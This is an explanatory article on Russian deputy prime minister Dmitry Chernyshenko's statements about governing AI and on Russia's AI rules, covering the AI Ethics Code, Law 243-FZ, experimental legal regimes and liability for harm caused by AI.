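# Dmitry Chernyshenko on AI regulation and Russia's experimental legal regimes

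## Chernyshenko's office and Russia's AI rules from 2020 to 2026

Dmitry Chernyshenko is a deputy prime minister of Russia. From January 2020 to May 2024 he was in charge of the government's digital policy, including artificial intelligence. In those years he became associated with the view that a state should govern AI mainly through voluntary codes and time-limited legal experiments, with as little strict statute as possible. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a binding law that sets duties according to risk. Russia had no permanent AI statute while Chernyshenko held the digital brief. It has had one since July 2026, Law 243-FZ on support for the development of AI, but other officials were behind it.

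### Who held the AI brief, and when

According to his Internet Governance Forum biography, Chernyshenko founded and ran Russian companies in computer graphics, advertising and sports marketing, headed the organising committee of the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, and in 2015 became chief executive of Gazprom-Media, one of the country's largest media groups. In January 2020 he joined Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin's new cabinet as deputy prime minister for the digital economy and innovation.

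Chernyshenko kept his rank in the May 2024 reshuffle but lost that brief. A government statement of 11 May, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted, put him in charge of education, science, youth policy and sport. Two days later the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, confirmed him by 432 votes to none. Its speaker listed his areas as science, higher education and education, according to Interfax's *State Duma approves Chernyshenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024).

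Digital policy went to Dmitry Grigorenko, a fellow deputy prime minister who also heads the government's administrative staff. Interfax's *State Duma approves Grigorenko as Russian deputy PM* (2024) lists digital development and communications among his new duties. In December 2024 Mishustin divided oversight of individual high-tech fields among his deputies and gave AI to Grigorenko, according to the government's press service, as cited in Interfax's *Russian Deputy PM Manturov to oversee matters to develop individual high-tech areas* (2024).

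Two bodies set up in 2026 confirm the handover. In February Vladimir Putin created a presidential commission on AI, co-chaired by Grigorenko and the Kremlin's deputy chief of staff, Maxim Oreshkin. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026) names the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and the chief executive of Sberbank among its members. In March Mishustin approved the members of a government subcommittee to coordinate the use of AI in the economy and the state. Grigorenko chairs that too, as the law firm KKMP noted in *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* (2026). Neither list of members includes Chernyshenko. Both lists are partial, so his absence proves little by itself, but the ministers for education and for science, whose fields he oversees, sit on Grigorenko's subcommittee.

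The date of a remark by Chernyshenko on AI matters because he was the official responsible for it only until May 2024. Since then, Grigorenko has spoken for the government on AI legislation, and the Ministry of Digital Development, under Maksut Shadayev, has drafted it.

### Soft law, self-regulation and experimental legal regimes

Soft law means codes, declarations and recommendations that guide conduct but that no court or regulator enforces. A health ministry's advice on how much salt to eat is soft law: some people follow it, and nobody pays a fine for ignoring it. In AI a common example is UNESCO's recommendation on ethics, which Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, also treat as soft law. (All three work for Sberbank, which builds AI models of its own.)

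Under self-regulation, companies in an industry write, adopt and enforce the rules themselves. American film studios do this with age ratings. Their trade association rates the films, and no law requires studios to submit them.

An experimental legal regime lets named participants depart from specified legal rules for a limited time in order to test a technology. For example, a town that bans bicycles from its parks might let one hire firm run them on two paths for a summer to see whether anyone gets hurt, while everyone else still has to obey the ban. Russian officials also call such a regime a "digital sandbox". Unlike soft law and self-regulation, it requires legislation, because only a law can exempt participants from existing legal rules.

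### From the 2020 concept to a bill

Russia legislated for experiments before it published its general policy. Law 123-FZ of April 2020 created an AI experiment in Moscow, and Law 258-FZ of July 2020 let the government set up experimental legal regimes for digital innovation more widely. On 19 August 2020, the government approved order 2129-r, a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. The concept favoured rules that encourage the technology, reserved restrictions for uses with a high risk of harm, and called for more self-regulation and ethics codes. It was a planning document and did not bind companies. The AI Ethics Code, which companies first signed in October 2021, took the same approach.

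By the time the concept expired, Grigorenko was in charge of AI regulation, and at first he changed little. In February 2025 he said, "We do not believe that now is the time to start with regulation" of AI's development and application, according to the translation in www1.ru's *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года*. The news site's paraphrase went further, saying the government had ruled out AI legislation for two years. In August 2025 the ministry produced a draft concept for the period to 2030, written with an alliance of large technology companies. It contained principles but no specific bills (www1.ru, 2025).

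In February 2026, Grigorenko's office described a framework law in preparation. According to the paraphrase in Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026), the law would focus on health care, education, the courts and public safety, where errors do the most harm. It would make the use of AI in a crime an aggravating circumstance and would also cover labelling, copyright and liability for errors. Businesses outside critical infrastructure would face no new mandatory rules.

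The draft law that the ministry published the next month proposed heavier regulation than this. Consultation ran from 18 March to 15 April (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*, 2026). www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026) describes a register of "trusted" models, content labelling, liability for deepfakes, and a requirement that models seeking official Russian status train on data from Russian sources. The planned start was September 2027.

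Companies objected, and by May the government had dropped the limits on training data, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Presidential Council for the Codification of Civil Legislation also objected, finding that parts of the text contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright, as the law firm Denuo reports in *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

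A different bill with a new name reached the government's legislative commission on 22 June. According to ServerNews' *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* (2026), it had 13 pages and 13 articles and covered only models with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The drafters had removed the ban on cross-border AI services, the "trusted" category, and the provisions on liability and on copyright in AI-created works. They had also made the mandatory labelling optional. www1.ru noted in *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) that the drafters had left several of these questions to later subordinate acts, so some of them may come back.

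### What Law 243-FZ does

The Duma passed the bill in all three readings within two days, the Russian technology news site CNews reported in *Как в России будут регулировать искусственный интеллект для поддержки духовно-нравственных ценностей* (2026). Putin signed it in late July. On the law's purpose, Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) quotes Grigorenko as saying, "It was important for us to give Russian AI its own color". Interfax paraphrases him as adding that models must fully comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values".

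The law applies to "large foundation models". Румянцев's *Один ум хорошо, а два лучше* gives the definition as a program that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level, learns from data, serves as a base for other software, handles many different tasks and has at least a billion parameters. His examples include the Russian GigaChat and YandexGPT and the foreign ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The definition excludes recommendation systems, computer vision and other narrow tools, according to Denuo.

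Three groups have duties, and they differ a good deal in weight:

- Anyone who offers a large foundation model to users must tell them who owns the rights to the output and on what terms they may use it. The provider must also make it possible to attach an AI warning to audio and visual material.
- Owners of sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let those users add such a warning when they post.
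- Developers of models with "sovereign" or "national" status must take security measures, set operating rules for the model and keep technical documentation on its limits.

People who use the models have no duties. The audience threshold comes from sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), which also reports that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties. Breaking the law therefore carries liability in principle but no stated sanction yet.

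The law's main innovation is to create two statuses for AI models, "sovereign" and "national". For either status, the developer must be a legal entity under majority Russian control, and the model must process and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The developer of a sovereign model must do all the work itself, using domestic components, and be able to reproduce the whole development cycle, including training. A national model may use foreign components, even another foundation model such as the Chinese Qwen or DeepSeek, if they have an open-source licence. A ministry official gave Sber's GigaChat as an example of a sovereign model and YandexGPT as an example of a national one, according to *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) in the government's newspaper, Российская газета.

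The status gives a developer state support and access to state data. It also allows training on copyrighted works without the owner's consent, if the developer holds a lawful copy or the work is publicly available without technical barriers. Personal data law still applies in full to anything collected this way. The government may also decide where only sovereign or national models are allowed, for instance in its own information systems. Organisations in such a sector that already use another model on 1 March 2027 may keep it until September 2032, if its data stay in Russia.

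The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, a year earlier than in the March draft. The duties listed above and the copyright exception take effect on 1 March 2027.

Critics of the shortened bill, including the software entrepreneur Natalya Kasperskaya, objected mostly to what had been removed. According to BFM.ru's *Касперская раскритиковала доработанный законопроект об ИИ* (2026), they said the bill failed to protect citizens' rights, left key terms undefined and could entrench the largest companies, though some in the market still preferred it to the first version. The legal scholar Бутаева (2026), in *Эксперт*, argued that a law on AI should set out the rights and duties of owners, developers and users, and that this one deals almost entirely with developers. She also objected that it permits training on authors' works without requiring the model to credit them.

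These complaints have merit. Much like the 2020 concept, the law requires little of most companies, and it leaves people harmed by an AI system in roughly the same position as before. But it regulates developers who want official status much more closely, and the draft decrees make this clearer.

### The decrees and the expert draft

Most of the law depends on decrees the government has not yet adopted. In August 2026 the ministry drafted one that would make it the lead body on AI safety. CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026) put the decree's cost to business at 3 billion roubles. CNews' *Минцифры получит полномочия координировать внедрение ИИ в России* (2026) reported that the cabinet was due to consider another proposal in early November, to have the ministry coordinate all work on AI adoption.

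The fullest package appeared on 27 November, when the ministry opened draft decrees under Law 243-FZ to public comment. Sostav.ru's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) gives the proposed route to official status:

1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences tests the model for compliance with the law and with the "cultural context".
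2. The developer applies to the ministry, which checks the papers and sends them to the security agencies for approval.
3. The government's commission on digital development decides, on a proposal from the AI subcommittee, the one Grigorenko heads.
4. The ministry enters the model in a public register.

Another draft would let developers request state data that is not yet in any catalogue, except personal data and legally protected secrets. In a press statement quoted by the news agency ПРАЙМ in *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026), the ministry promised safer AI services and gave 1 March 2027 as the start date for the main provisions. Neither outlet reported a draft list of the sectors closed to other models or a scale of penalties. The day before the package appeared, Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy to run to 2036, according to *Минцифры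 определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026) from Life.ru, an outlet that the ministry helps to fund.

In October 2026 a group of experts published a separate draft law "on the safe use of artificial intelligence systems", which takes up provisions the government had cut. According to *Закон для нейросети* (Российская газета, 2026), the draft would set requirements for the makers and operators of AI systems and divide responsibility for errors between them. It would also create a register of trusted systems, give people the right to refuse to deal with a neural network in certain cases, and require a human to review significant decisions. The register and the liability rules closely resemble parts of the ministry's abandoned March text.

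Company representatives who spoke to the newspaper were wary. Valentin Malykh of MWS AI, part of the telecoms group MTS, said that a bill took about half a year to pass the last Duma, while new leading models now appear every week. Sergey Karpovich of the IT group T1 preferred a framework law with the technical detail in decrees, a structure Law 243-FZ already roughly has. The financial technology entrepreneur Denis Astafyev wanted obligations to depend on risk, with monitoring and repeat checks for AI used in medicine but no comparable requirements for a greeting-card generator.

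Grigorenko has given no sign of wanting the stricter version. At a forum in Moscow on 8 October, he called for common international rules that would set a framework for AI without restricting the technology. He said that every technology is "born" outside regulation and that the question of rules arises once it is in mass use. Самусенко (2026) paraphrases both remarks in *Григоренко*.

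## What Chernyshenko has said about governing AI

Grigorenko's remark that every technology is "born" outside regulation is close to what Chernyshenko argued five years earlier, when he still oversaw digital policy. Chernyshenko explained his views on AI rules mostly in the autumn of 2021, around the signing of the AI Ethics Code. After that he talked about AI mainly as a source of economic growth and, once his portfolio had changed, as a tool for science and schools. In October 2026 he returned to regulation, and one news agency reported that he called it unavoidable.

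### The signing forum, October 2021

On 26 October 2021 Chernyshenko spoke in Moscow at the first international forum on AI ethics, where companies and universities signed a code of ethics for AI. According to HSE University, which helped draft the code and signed it, he recalled that Putin had asked the AI community in December 2020 to write one.

HSE quotes him as saying that citizens had to feel confident that their rights were protected and that the country needed "to develop regulatory and ethical regulation of this sphere". The English is clumsy, but it puts state rules next to ethical ones, so he was asking for more than self-regulation even at the launch of a voluntary code. HSE also paraphrases him as naming transparency, the protection of human rights, and precise wording as the code's key principles.

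TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021) quotes Chernyshenko as saying that more than 100 state, commercial and scientific organisations "will sign the Code by the end of 2021". The state news agency also paraphrases him as saying that more than 500 experts had taken part in the discussions and that the drafters had worked through over 300 proposals.

The forecast was probably wrong. A month later he counted 25 signatories and still expected about 100 by New Year. The news list on the *AI Ethics Code* website gives a total of about 30 after AI Journey, Sberbank's annual conference, and shows no further signing round until a conference in 2022. The total passed 200 in 2023.

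### The November 2021 interview

Chernyshenko gave the fullest account of his position in an interview with the business daily Коммерсантъ (2021), which printed it on 25 November in a supplement on AI. His answers appear as direct quotations in Russian.

He described the code as "soft" regulation made up of recommendations. He said companies and research bodies were showing interest in ethical self-regulation, which was more flexible for the industry and was for now essentially an alternative to stricter state regulation. Self-regulation allowed quick decisions in driverless transport, medicine and security, he said. The government would provide the organisation, recommend that public authorities, research bodies and state companies bring all their AI projects into line with the code's principles, and check progress at a yearly forum.

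When the interviewer asked whether the code might become compulsory in some industries, Chernyshenko said that ethics complements legal regulation and technical standards "and cannot replace them". He said soft rules reduce the risk of error where strict ones are not yet possible. The government was not talking about restrictions or binding documents, he said, "at least until we see direct risks" of breaches of the ethical provisions. He did not explain what would count as a direct risk, who would judge it, or what kind of rule would follow.

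Some of his other answers fit poorly with his reputation as an official who wanted little law. He said AI in the social sphere needs heavier legal regulation and should be introduced more slowly, because mistakes have more serious consequences there than anywhere else. He pointed to a programme of about 200 technical standards, 21 of them due by the end of that year, and to work under way on legal acts for health care and transport. He also cited Law 258-FZ and its companion, Law 331-FZ, as evidence that the state gives regulation a large role, but he said those laws were meant to remove administrative barriers and speed up the adoption of AI.

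Chernyshenko came closest to comparing Russia with other countries when answering a question about public trust. A poll by the state-owned pollster VTsIOM had found that 48% of Russians trusted AI. He attributed this partly to AI's gradual introduction, which lets companies build up a "critical mass of incidents" and work out how to respond to them. In "Western countries", he said, rapid growth had led to accidents, such as when a navigation system sent a car into an area of forest fires. He named no country, company or date. He was discussing how fast companies adopt AI, and did not mention the law that the EU was then preparing.

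### From rules to growth, 2022 to 2024

In March 2022 Chernyshenko made a forecast about driverless cars. Most of his other reported remarks over the next two years were about AI's effect on the economy. Interfax's *AI implementation in Russia's economy to bring 1-trln-ruble effect in coming years* (2022) quotes him as saying at AI Journey in November 2022 that AI would add "exactly 1 trillion rubles" to the economy within a couple of years. TASS's *Third of Russian companies use artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying in March 2024 that the effect was already more than a trillion rubles and that a third of Russian companies used AI, but it gives no method for either figure. At another AI Journey session, he named support for research as a primary goal of the national AI strategy, according to a paraphrase in HSE University's *HSE’S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ*.

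A brief search found no direct statements by Chernyshenko on how to regulate generative AI or deepfakes (AI-made fake images, video or voices). The closest it found to a comment on the EU's approach was his 2021 remark about Western countries. The search did not cover the government's own website, so he may have spoken on any of these subjects.

### Science, schools and the state, 2026

RIA Novosti paraphrased Chernyshenko as saying on 1 September 2026, the first day of the school year, that AI would never replace a teacher (*Искусственный интеллект никогда не заменит учителя, считает Чернышенко*, 2026).

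Two weeks later, in a lecture at the International Youth Festival, he discussed the code again and quoted its rule that responsibility for decisions based on AI recommendations "must still remain with a human", as the state broadcaster RT reported in *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026). According to RT's paraphrase, he also urged his audience to think critically when using neural networks.

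The English text of the *AI Ethics Code* is broader than Chernyshenko's statement because it makes a "person" responsible for all consequences of an AI system's operation, including those that involve no human decision. It is also looser because it defines a person as an individual or a legal entity, so the responsible party may be a company.

On 9 October, at a technology forum in Innopolis, a new town for the IT industry in Tatarstan, he named four principles for introducing AI into science and education:

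- preserving critical thinking
- reducing educational inequality
- making the results of assessment more reliable
- relying on traditional values

Tatar-inform's *Чернышенко назвал четыре принципа внедрения ИИ в науку и образование* (2026) quotes Chernyshenko directly on all four principles. RIA Novosti's *Чернышенко назвал принципы использования ИИ в науке и образовании* (2026) quotes him at greater length on the first two. On inequality, he said that AI can widen the gap between those who know how to use it and those who do not. This is a practical worry because AI is already widely used. According to another RIA Novosti report, he said the same day that 93% of young Russians use it. Neither account of the principles mentions a rule, a deadline or a body to carry them out.

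Tatar-inform, a state-backed regional agency, also paraphrases him as saying that state regulation of how people use AI is unavoidable, and that many countries are already moving toward it as they create sovereign AI spaces. This is the clearest evidence that he does not favor self-regulation alone, but it is a single paraphrase that does not appear in RIA's account of the principles. If it is accurate, his reason for state rules had changed. In 2021 he would have accepted compulsion in response to direct risks, but the reason reported in 2026, a month after the main provisions of Law 243-FZ took effect, was national sovereignty.

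At AI Journey in late November, he said that AI was unlikely to replace scientists very soon, but that powerful models working as agents were already substantially changing how research is done. He described the year's main trend as AI becoming a "co-author of scientific discoveries". RIA Novosti's *Чернышенко рассказал, заменит ли ИИ ученых* (2026) quotes these remarks directly but reports nothing from the speech about rules.

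### How the AI Ethics Code works

The code that Chernyshenko promoted in 2021 and quoted again in 2026 is a short document. Sberbank and the other companies in the AI Alliance, an industry group, wrote it with the government's Analytical Center and the economy ministry. It covers only civil uses of AI, and only ethical questions that laws and technical regulations do not already settle. Its term "AI actors" includes developers, data suppliers, operators, customers and people who write regulations.

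The drafters used verbs of different strength. Signatories "must" obey national law, protect personal data and use each system for its intended purpose, much of which the law already required. They "should" keep AI systems under human supervision and should not hand moral choices over to them. They "are encouraged" to assess risks and to tell users when they are dealing with an AI, if the exchange affects their rights or a critical part of their lives. The drafters also prohibited any use of a system capable of purposefully harming people, property or the environment.

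Under the code, signatories should check that their data and algorithms do not entail *intentional* discrimination. Коммерсантъ reported that Alexander Krainov of the technology company Yandex told the 2021 forum that discrimination often has nothing to do with a developer's prejudice. A model can pick up correlations that the developer never sees, for example between a name and a nationality. The code's wording is weaker for such cases, only encouraging companies to build tools that find and prevent the problem.

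The drafters did not rely on self-regulation at all for "general" AI, meaning systems with broad abilities. They wrote that its use should be under state control.

Each signatory appoints an AI ethics officer within two months of joining and may set up an internal ethics commission. A central commission considers applications and keeps a public register. Andrey Neznamov of Sberbank chairs it, and its members include people from Yandex, the telecoms group MTS, several universities and the Analytical Center. Companies that the code covers therefore help supervise it, as expected under self-regulation.

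The commission's working groups draft more specific guidance. There were six by 2025, according to the Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025). Documents developed from the code included declarations on generative AI and on general-purpose robots, guidelines on digital replicas of people, and a separate code for health care. The code's own bodies produced these documents, which are therefore not evidence of Chernyshenko's views on generative AI.

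The code's website now gives an undated total of 1,294 signatories. The total had passed 400 by the summer of 2024, and 423 organisations then joined at a single technology congress. That congress accounts for about a third of all signatories, which suggests that signing takes little effort.

The code contains no fine, suspension or expulsion for signatories that break it. Anyone can report unethical use of AI through the website, and the commission promises to review the message and reply. One working group is responsible for assessing whether signatories comply. The code also allows for a public collection of the best and worst practices, which could in theory embarrass a company.

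The nearest thing to a sanction is a clause under which joining and following the code "may be taken into account" in decisions about support. A company with a bad record might lose a grant, but the clause does not specify who would decide this or on what evidence.

### Vague wording and voluntary rules

In August 2022 Ludmila Bogatyreva, head of digital solutions at the agency Polylog, complained that the code was full of ambiguous wording. Her example was "reasonably applicable", which she read as limiting the duty of human supervision. She asked what its criteria were and said the market needed clearer, more specific rules, according to TASS's *Code of AI ethics does not contain exact technology definitions*.

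In the English text, the phrase comes one sentence later than Bogatyreva suggested, where it weakens the code more because it qualifies the duty to let a person cancel or prevent an AI system's "socially and legally significant decisions". A bank that turns down loans by algorithm could sign the code, offer no human review, and argue that review was not reasonably applicable. Bogatyreva was right about this clause, even though Chernyshenko had listed precise wording among the code's key principles.

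Anna Serebryanikova, president of the Big Data Association, objected on the day of the signing that a declaration was not enough. She told TASS that companies and the government needed working procedures, and that norms nobody applied were unlikely to improve anyone's life. But she also supported starting with voluntary rules, because self-regulation keeps the rules flexible and ethical norms are hard to turn into rigid legal ones before people have had time to assess and agree on them. She thought it right that state regulation lags behind technology.

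Industry representatives disagreed about whether the code should be compulsory. Andrzej Arshavsky of the oil company Gazprom Neft called the signing a declaration and, in a good sense, an advertising campaign. He said coercion "will kill everything good in this initiative". Olga Minaeva of the software company ABBYY wanted binding requirements in sensitive fields such as medicine, for instance an instruction to state companies to work only with developers that follow the code. Ruslan Ibragimov of MTS expected that if enough companies applied the code, it would become a business custom, which Russian law recognises as a source of law. Коммерсантъ reported all three views, along with a Council of Europe survey of 260 officials, businesspeople and researchers from different countries. Most respondents wanted stricter state regulation and thought recommendations were not solving practical problems.

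The documents that followed the code give some support to the argument for flexibility. Within four years, the code's bodies had produced guidance on digital replicas and generative AI, subjects that barely came up in the 2021 debate. It is much harder to tell how far companies changed their behaviour as a result.

### His argument, step by step

Chernyshenko never set out his case as a formal argument. Put together from his remarks of 2021, it runs roughly as follows:

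1. AI systems operate at scale, so one mistake can affect a huge number of people. He stated this at the forum and again in the interview.
2. In some fields strict rules are not yet possible. He stated this but gave no reason. Presumably he meant that lawmakers do not yet know enough about how the technology will behave.
3. Voluntary rules reduce the risk of error in those fields in the meantime. Stated.
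4. Self-regulation is more flexible than state regulation and allows quicker decisions. Stated.
5. At this stage, regulation should help research and new products. Stated.
6. Companies will mostly keep to rules they have signed, even if nobody can punish them for breaking them. Inferred.
7. Direct risks will become visible early enough for the state to act before the harm is serious. Inferred from his condition for compulsion.

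Chernyshenko said the state should hold back binding rules on AI until direct risks appear, except in the social sphere, where he wanted heavier regulation from the start. His position seems to be that the state should rely on codes and experiments for now.

Chernyshenko's first premise, that one mistake can reach millions of users, is awkward for him because it is as much a reason to write rules before a mistake happens as to wait for better knowledge. Which reason weighs more depends on the two premises he left unstated.

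The evidence for the sixth is weak. The number of signatories measures how many organisations were willing to sign, and signing requires very little of them. The evidence for the seventh looks even weaker. Chernyshenko expected companies to learn from a "critical mass of incidents", so he accepted that some harm would come first. The government can also learn from that harm, but only if somebody reports it. The code encourages developers to warn one another about critical vulnerabilities, but it does not require them to report accidents to the state or the public.

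## What the experimental regime laws allow and who answers for harm

The laws on experimental legal regimes require more of companies than the AI Ethics Code does. Participants must report on their work, officials can remove them from a regime, and since January 2025 a commission must investigate when AI injures someone or damages property. These rules have gaps and apply only to companies that have joined a regime.

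### Law 123-FZ and the Moscow experiment

Two Duma deputies, Alexander Zhukov and Irina Belykh, sponsored the bill that became Law 123-FZ. The law let the Moscow government set the experiment's conditions, according to Interfax's *Moscow may serve as AI testing ground* (2020). The experiment was to run for five years, from 1 July 2020 to 1 July 2025. Clifford Chance's *Moscow Acts as Test-bed for Russian AI Regulation* (2020) quotes the law's definition of AI as technology that imitates human cognitive functions and gives results "at least comparable" with those of human intellectual work.

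Companies and sole traders working on AI in Moscow could join the experiment once the city had added them to a register. The main aim was to find out how AI technologies work and which parts of the economy need them, and then to decide whether to change the law, according to Lidings' *Starting from 1 July 2020 an experiment will be conducted in Moscow*.

Participants mainly gained access to data. Law 123-FZ amended two articles of the personal data statute, one listing the grounds for processing such data and one restricting sensitive categories such as health. Participants could then process anonymised personal data, including health data, without asking each person for consent. For example, a developer could train a diagnostic model on chest scans after the clinic had removed the patients' names.

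Under Russian law, data are "anonymised" if nobody can tell whose they are without additional information. Anyone who has that information can identify the people. EU law calls such data pseudonymised and still protects them as personal data.

### Setting up a regime under Law 258-FZ

Gowling WLG's *A new experimental legal framework in Russia shows the perils and promise* traces the broader Law 258-FZ to problems the Moscow law raised. Putin signed Law 258-FZ on 31 July 2020, and it took effect on 28 January 2021, according to Debevoise's *Russia Adopts Law on Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020). The law covers medicine, transport, farming, finance, distance selling, construction, public services and industry, and the government may add other fields.

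Yandex's application to run driverless cars went through the procedure in the July 2021 edition of Law 258-FZ, which has five main steps:

1. A company, sole trader or public body sends the Ministry of Economic Development a proposal with a risk assessment and a draft programme for the regime. In finance, the Bank of Russia takes the ministry's place.
2. The ministry has 15 working days to check that the applicant qualifies. Foreign companies do not, and nor do Russian companies in which offshore firms hold half or more of the capital.
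3. The regulator for the sector, the government of the region concerned and a business association chosen by the federal government have 25 working days to give their opinions.
4. The ministry has another 15 working days to form its own view.
5. The government has 30 working days to decide. If it agrees, it issues a decree that establishes the regime and approves the programme.

If the opinions of the ministry, the regulator and the region conflict, a coordinating body tries to settle the dispute and refuses the proposal if it cannot. Only their views can trigger this step. An objection from the business association alone does not, so the association has less power than its place in the procedure suggests.

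Officials were reviewing Yandex's proposal in September 2021, and the government issued its decree in March 2022. The deadlines above add up to 85 working days, or about four months, so Yandex waited at least a month longer than the basic timetable allows. The delay could have come from a disagreement between the reviewers or from a slow ministry.

At the third step for a similar proposal, from Sber Automotive Technologies and several partners, the Ministry of Economic Development (Минэкономразвития России) sent reviewers a letter with the proposal and a draft of the government decree. The reviewers therefore already had a legal text to comment on, which probably makes it easier to ask for changes than to refuse outright. In December 2022 the government set up a regime for driverless transport services in several regions, apparently the one these companies had asked for.

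### What a programme can switch off

In practice, the programme is the most important part of the decree. It lists the legal provisions that do not apply to participants and the ones that replace them. It also sets the territory, the term (capped at three years before the 2026 amendments), the safety measures, the inspecting body and the indicators for judging success.

A programme can override a federal law only if that law expressly permits it. Parliament therefore had to add permissions to existing laws, which it did with Law 331-FZ in July 2021. One of them lets a programme adjust the basic definitions in the road safety law, which is necessary for driverless cars. Yandex's proposal was under review two months later.

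Law 258-FZ bars experimental regimes from restricting constitutional rights or giving participants tax breaks. It also bars experiments with state secrets, the security of critical information infrastructure, or goods whose sale is banned or restricted, and it excludes activities with a "high risk" of damage to the vital interests of people, society or the state. But the law sets no threshold for high risk, and its list of eligible fields includes medicine and driverless vehicles, so this last exclusion probably does little to keep dangerous technology out.

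The 2021 edition also added provisions on anonymised data to the general law, with tighter conditions. A programme that allows participants to process such data must forbid them from passing it on, and a participant that leaves must destroy the data it holds.

### Monitoring, suspension and the end of a regime

The ministry, the sector regulator and the business association all monitor a regime. Participants keep a register of the people they deal with under the regime and must consider complaints from anyone whose rights it has infringed. They submit final reports 70 working days before the regime ends, or 25 if it lasts a year or less. The ministry then has 30 working days to write a joint assessment, and must hold a public discussion.

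One weakness of this arrangement is that the applicant writes the first draft of the programme, including the indicators, and later supplies much of the evidence on whether it has met them. Officials check both, but a company has a strong incentive to choose indicators it expects to meet.

The rules on removal are fairly lenient. The ministry can suspend a participant until it corrects its violations, and can expel one that commits more than two breaches of the programme in a calendar year, or more than one gross breach. A company can therefore commit one gross breach and stay in the regime, unless the programme is stricter.

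The government can also suspend a whole regime for up to three months. The statute does not list an accident as a ground for suspension, so whether a serious crash would stop all the cars in a driverless regime depends on that regime's programme. The government can end a regime early if unforeseen risks emerge that participants cannot remove, or if officials find violations of people's rights.

When a regime nears its end, the three monitoring bodies decide whether its special rules could apply to everyone, could do so after changes, or should not. If they decide against it, the regime lapses and participants return to the ordinary rules. If they decide in favor, the ministry proposes a change to the general law, and the government either accepts the proposal or extends the regime by a year. A 2024 amendment also allows a regime to be extended for up to three years with changed conditions.

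Extensions have been common. In *Эксперименты с цифровыми инновациями разрешат без правового барьера* (2026), the legal news agency РАПСИ reports that the authorities had extended six of the seven programmes nearing their end and were preparing to extend two more. These figures are inconsistent, since six and two make eight. The law also prolongs a regime while participants wait for new general rules, so an extension doesn't necessarily mean that an experiment failed. But the extensions do suggest that three years were seldom enough to reach a decision.

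### Who pays when something goes wrong

Participants in an experimental regime are not immune from claims. Under Law 258-FZ, whoever causes harm to a person's life, health or property, or to a company's property, must pay for it under civil law, even if they acted lawfully. The Civil Code provides compensation for harm from lawful acts only where a statute requires it, as this one does. An operator whose driverless taxi hits a cyclist therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that the taxi followed its programme exactly.

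When Yandex applied, a programme could require liability insurance. According to a summary on a local government site (*Предусмотрено страхование рисков при реализации экспериментального правового режима*), Law 169-FZ of 8 July 2024 made this insurance compulsory for participating companies and sole traders from 5 January 2025, including cover for harm caused by AI. The law also requires the government to report to parliament on the regimes every year.

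Law 169-FZ also made regimes easier to start. According to Moscow Polytechnic University's digest of transport regulation (2024), the law cut the minimum time for reviewing and establishing a regime from 90 working days to 50 and dropped the requirement that the head of an applicant organization have no criminal record.

If AI used in a regime causes harm, the regulator must now set up a commission to establish the circumstances. The commission looks at the nature and extent of the harm, its possible causes and ways to prevent a repeat. Its conclusion can be grounds for suspending the participant, according to Garant's *Procedure for the work of the commission for reviewing cases of harm* (2025). Civil law still governs compensation.

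Battakhov and Ovchinnikova (2024), in *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence*, find that each regime's programme sets the insured events, the sums and the payment procedure, so there seems to be no common minimum level of cover. They argue that legislation should set these terms because companies must buy the insurance. Otherwise, a victim's protection can vary from one regime to the next.

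They also object that the law does not identify clearly enough who is liable. Several specialists contribute to an AI system, and under the Civil Code a liability policy protects only the person who is responsible. If an operator insures itself and a court then blames the firm that wrote the car's vision software, the policy might not pay. The bill behind the 2024 law included ways to identify those responsible for AI incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*, but finding out who was involved does not determine how to divide the blame.

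Battakhov and Ovchinnikova would also like the rules to cover environmental damage. For AI, it may matter more that the law covers only harm to life, health and property, since an algorithm that wrongly refuses someone a public service does not clearly harm any of these.

### AI used outside a regime

Neither the insurance duty nor the commissions apply to AI outside an experimental regime. Law 243-FZ does not seem to set liability rules for such AI, since its drafters removed the liability provisions and Российская газета mentions none in its summary of the signed law.

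A patient harmed by an ordinary hospital's diagnostic software, for example, must therefore rely on the general rules of the Civil Code. The patient has to prove the harm and its cause, and the defendant can avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault. The cause is harder to prove, because the hospital and the developer hold the records and no official commission has to collect them. Victims of car accidents are in a better position because a vehicle's owner is normally liable regardless of fault.

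Chernyshenko's policy is to hold back binding rules until direct risks appear, but the duty to investigate covers only a small, supervised group. According to РАПСИ, there have been 19 regimes since 2021, with about 225 participants. AI in everyday use reaches far more people, and the state has no comparable way to learn what went wrong there.

### The June 2026 amendments

Until 2026 a regime needed a "legal barrier", meaning an existing rule that made the innovation impossible or much harder to introduce. Driverless cars met this requirement because traffic law assumes a driver, but many uses of AI had trouble meeting it because no specific rule prohibited or mentioned them. РАПСИ, citing the explanatory note to the amending bill, reports that attempts to start regimes for driverless ground vehicles at airports and for the exchange of industrial data failed for the same reason.

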